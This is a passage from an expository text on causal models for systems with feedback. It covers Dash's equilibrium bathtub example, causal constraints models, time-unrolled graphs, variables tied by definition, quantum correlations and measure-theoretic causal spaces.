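The class of simple models includes all acyclic models, and *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) adopts this wider class because it keeps the most convenient properties of acyclic models. The do-calculus still works, with a stricter test in place of d-separation. Factorisation also holds in a weaker form. If separate loops share no background terms, the joint probability splits into one factor for each loop instead of one for each variable.

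### Systems that have settled

Researchers often model a system at equilibrium, the state in which it comes to rest, and then intervene on the model. In a real experiment, one intervenes on the changing system and then lets it settle. Dash (2003) proves in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* that these two procedures can give different results.

A filling bathtub is one of Dash's examples. Suppose water flows in at 6 litres a minute, and the drain lets out 0.2 litres a minute for each centimetre of depth. The water settles at 30 cm, where the outflow equals the inflow. If someone widens the drain so that it lets out 0.3 litres a minute per centimetre, the outflow jumps to 9 litres a minute, then returns to 6 as the water level falls to 20 cm.

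In records of settled bathtubs, the outflow therefore always equals the inflow, whatever the size of the drain. A program that looks for independences would draw inflow → outflow → depth ← drain. A plumber would instead draw arrows from the inflow and the drain to the depth, and from the depth and the drain to the outflow. The plumber's graph also fits the records, but it violates faithfulness, because the drain's direct effect on the outflow exactly cancels its effect through the depth. The two graphs disagree about some interventions:

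| Action | Learned graph | Plumber's graph | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the drain to 0.3 | Depth 20, outflow 6 | Depth 20, outflow 6 | Depth 20, outflow 6 |
| Hold the depth at 20 cm | Outflow 6 | Outflow 4 | Outflow 4 |
| Pump out 5 litres a minute, whatever the depth | Depth 25 | Depth 30 | The bath overflows |

No DAG can get the last row right, because the water never settles.

Dash ran a standard search program on simulated bathtubs, and it recovered four different graphs in turn as the time between observations changed. According to *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021), the graph Dash learned from equilibrium data has no straightforward causal interpretation.

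Weinberger's *Intervening and Letting Go* defends such graphs. He argues that letting go of a variable is as real an action as holding it, and that a system's causal relations can depend on which of the two someone does. A gas in a sealed container has the graph temperature → pressure ← volume. Under a movable piston, the weight on the piston fixes the pressure, and the graph is temperature → volume ← pressure. Weinberger sees no reason to prefer one graph to the other. This is a fair defence of the bathtub's learned graph as long as nobody touches the depth or the outflow, but an agent deciding whether to bail out water would need to know when the graph stops applying.

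*Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) attributes the problem to the link between equations and variables. If an intervention specifies which equation it replaces, the order of the two operations makes no difference. The settled bathtub obeys two equations, inflow = outflow and outflow = drain × depth. The first comes from the depth's rate of change, so holding the depth fixed should replace the first equation, and the second then gives the correct outflow of 4. The learned graph uses the second equation to compute the depth, so the do-operator deletes that equation instead. Forré and Mooij suggest that for cyclic systems in general, it may be a mistake to think of interventions as acting on variables instead of on constraints.

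### Laws that belong to no variable

The ideal gas law states that, for a fixed amount of gas, pressure times volume is proportional to temperature, but the law isn't the causal mechanism for any one of these variables. Halving the volume doubles the pressure if a heat bath keeps the temperature constant, but halves the temperature if cooling keeps the pressure constant.

*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) considers a gas of fixed volume, where the gas law relates pressure to temperature. A model with one equation per variable has to include this law twice, once to compute pressure from temperature and once to compute temperature from pressure. Intervening to set both variables removes both copies, so the model allows combinations of pressure and temperature that the gas could not have.

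Their alternative is a causal constraints model. Each constraint consists of an equation and a list of the sets of variables that someone can set without switching it off. The gas law is active under every intervention, so setting pressure and temperature to incompatible values leaves the model without a solution, as it should. For the bathtub, two constraints are enough:

| Constraint | Active unless someone sets |
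|---|---|
| inflow = outflow | the depth |
| outflow = drain × depth | the outflow |

These constraints give the correct result for every action in the earlier table. With the pump running, the first constraint requires 6 = 5, so there is no solution, which is correct because the water never settles.

Blom and colleagues also prove that some systems need this extra flexibility. In their example, an enzyme binds a substrate to form a complex, which then releases a product and frees the enzyme. Substrate flows in steadily and product flows out. With the rates from their simulation, the complex settles at a concentration of 0.364, and the substrate and free enzyme settle at concentrations that multiply to 0.509. Their individual concentrations depend on the total amount of enzyme at the start, free and bound. The substrate settles at 0.8 if that total is 1 and at 0.31 if it is 2.

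Experiments that hold three of the four concentrations fixed determine the structural equation for the fourth. None of these equations contains the starting amounts, so together they cannot determine where the undisturbed reaction settles. A constraints model can add the constraint that the total amount of enzyme stays the same unless someone sets the enzyme or the complex.

Blom and colleagues prove that a constraints model exists for every system whose differential equations have a unique solution under each intervention. They prove this by writing a separate constraint for each set of variables one could intervene on, much like the list of storm probabilities an agent could use to bet without a graph. The practical value of these models therefore depends on finding a short set of constraints, as in the bathtub. They acknowledge that these models lack the intuitive graphs of structural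 models.

*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Kalinin, 2026) stores such a law without a direction and adds one when someone intervenes. The intervention has to name the variable being set and the variable the law then determines. For example, setting the volume and solving for the pressure turns the gas law into arrows from volume and temperature to pressure. If these arrows create no cycle with the rest of the model, the ordinary do-calculus applies. An agent that used the law this way would have a different DAG for each kind of experiment, and would fail any test that required one DAG for all of them.

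### Unrolling in time

The standard reply to examples of feedback is that they leave out time. If each variable has a separate copy for each moment, and each copy depends only on earlier ones, the cycles disappear, as they would for the barometer in the sealed chamber. *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* notes that one can approximate differential equations in this way. Kalinin reports that Pearl made a related reply about supply and demand, arguing that a more detailed set of directed mechanisms explains the equilibrium, which therefore requires no new kind of causal relation. Kalinin agrees that a deeper level exists in the cases he considers, and identifies it with the differential equations.

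Unrolling shows why the solution is missing. Suppose that each variable in the three-variable example depends on the others at the previous step. Without intervention, the system reaches its unique solution after three steps from any starting point. If someone holds x₃ at c, x₁ changes by u₁ + u₂ + c every two steps and never settles. The unrolled model still has a well-defined distribution at every step and meets both conditions.

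A graph with a separate copy of each variable for every time step can be large. Suppose the bathtub has a base of one square metre, so that each litre raises the water by 0.1 cm. The gap between the depth and its resting level then shrinks by 2% a minute, and an empty bath takes 228 minutes to come within 1% of that level. With one copy of the depth and one of the outflow for each minute, the graph has 456 variables. With one-second steps, it has about 27,600. The same few rules apply at every step, so there is little more to learn, but predicting where the water will settle takes many more calculations.

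Unrolling can also require new kinds of variables. Weinberger's dynamic model of the gas under a piston has eight variables instead of three, because it adds the rate at which the volume changes, the acceleration, the forces on the top and bottom of the piston, and the mass on top of it.

The steps must also be short enough. In hourly records of the bathtub, the gap closes by about 70% between records. The depth and the outflow influence each other many times in that hour, so the loop reappears within a single step. Kalinin limits the argument to systems in which influences take time to travel. The reply is convincing for these systems, and it suits many agents, since a world model that predicts the next state from the current state and action already has this form. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) describes static causal models as compressed representations of such dynamics.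 An agent might reasonably keep only the compressed version, even if that version fits no DAG.

### Variables tied by definition

Time doesn't help when variables are related by definition. Blom and colleagues give the example of a salad dressing described by its amounts of oil and vinegar and the share of each. With 100 ml of oil and 50 ml of vinegar, the oil's share is two-thirds. In a DAG with arrows from the amounts to the shares, setting the oil's share to 0.9 would leave both amounts unchanged, which is impossible. An agent that understood fractions would reject this prediction and ask whether to add oil or remove vinegar, as with the two ways of changing total cholesterol. It would therefore fail the stability condition for these variables, but it could pass if we described the dressing only by its amounts of oil and vinegar.

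Whether a system has a DAG can depend on the choice of variables, even when no variable is redundant. No DAG describes the positions of the two masses, but one does describe their midpoint and the gap between them, which contain the same information. Fixing the gap with a rigid rod leaves the midpoint at 1.5 metres, whatever the rod's length. Holding the midpoint elsewhere leaves the gap at 1 metre. Neither variable affects the other, so a graph with no arrows correctly predicts the result of both interventions.

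Leaving out a variable can also make ordinary structural equations sufficient. Blom and colleagues show that if nobody can set the concentration of the complex in the enzyme reaction, such equations for the other three concentrations correctly describe every remaining intervention, although the equations still form a loop. Any claim that an agent's model is or is not causal therefore needs to specify the variables and the interventions.

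### Quantum correlations

Quantum physics poses a different problem. Venkatesh (2021), in *Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories*, explains that the conflict between Bell's theorem and classical models, discussed earlier for entangled photons, appears in the correlations between distant measurements. A classical graph can reproduce these correlations, for example with an arrow from the setting of one measuring device to the result at the other. But changing the setting never alters how often each distant result occurs, so the arrow's effects on those frequencies must cancel out exactly. Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens showed that every classical causal graph for such correlations needs finely tuned parameters of this kind. An agent could therefore predict the experiments perfectly without having a faithful DAG for them.

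### Interventions without a graph

Junhyung Park and colleagues drop the graph in *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality*. Their causal space consists of an observational distribution and a collection of kernels, one for each group of variables. Each kernel gives the distribution of the whole system after an intervention sets that group to particular values. The only two axioms are that intervening on no variables gives the observational distribution, and that the variables in an intervention take the values they are set to.

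Kernels can easily describe the two masses. The kernel for the first mass puts the second at 2.25 when the first is at 1.5, and the kernel for the second puts the first at 1.125 when the second is at 2.25. These positions don't conflict, because no axiom connects the two kernels.

If someone sets one group of variables and then another, the original kernel for both groups together gives the result. The altered model is always a valid causal space, so the half of the stability condition that requires this holds automatically. The other half, factorisation along the cut graph, has no meaning without a graph and so cannot be required. One could still check whether a particular causal space matches a DAG by testing whether a single set of mechanisms reproduces all its kernels.

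This freedom makes the framework a weak test of an agent. A causal space can give a storm a probability of 0.1 after someone forces the needle down, which no causal Bayesian network that fits the weather records can do. An agent also can't use the axioms to work out the effects of one intervention from those of another. The 27 distributions for the three weather variables contain 37 independent numbers. An agent with only a causal space would have to learn each of them separately, while an agent with the true graph would need only five.

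A causal space must also assign a distribution to every setting of its variables. Unless it includes time, it can't represent the bath having no resting state when someone pumps water out. If its variables included the shares of oil and vinegar in a dressing, it would need a distribution even for the impossible mixture of 60% oil and 60% vinegar.
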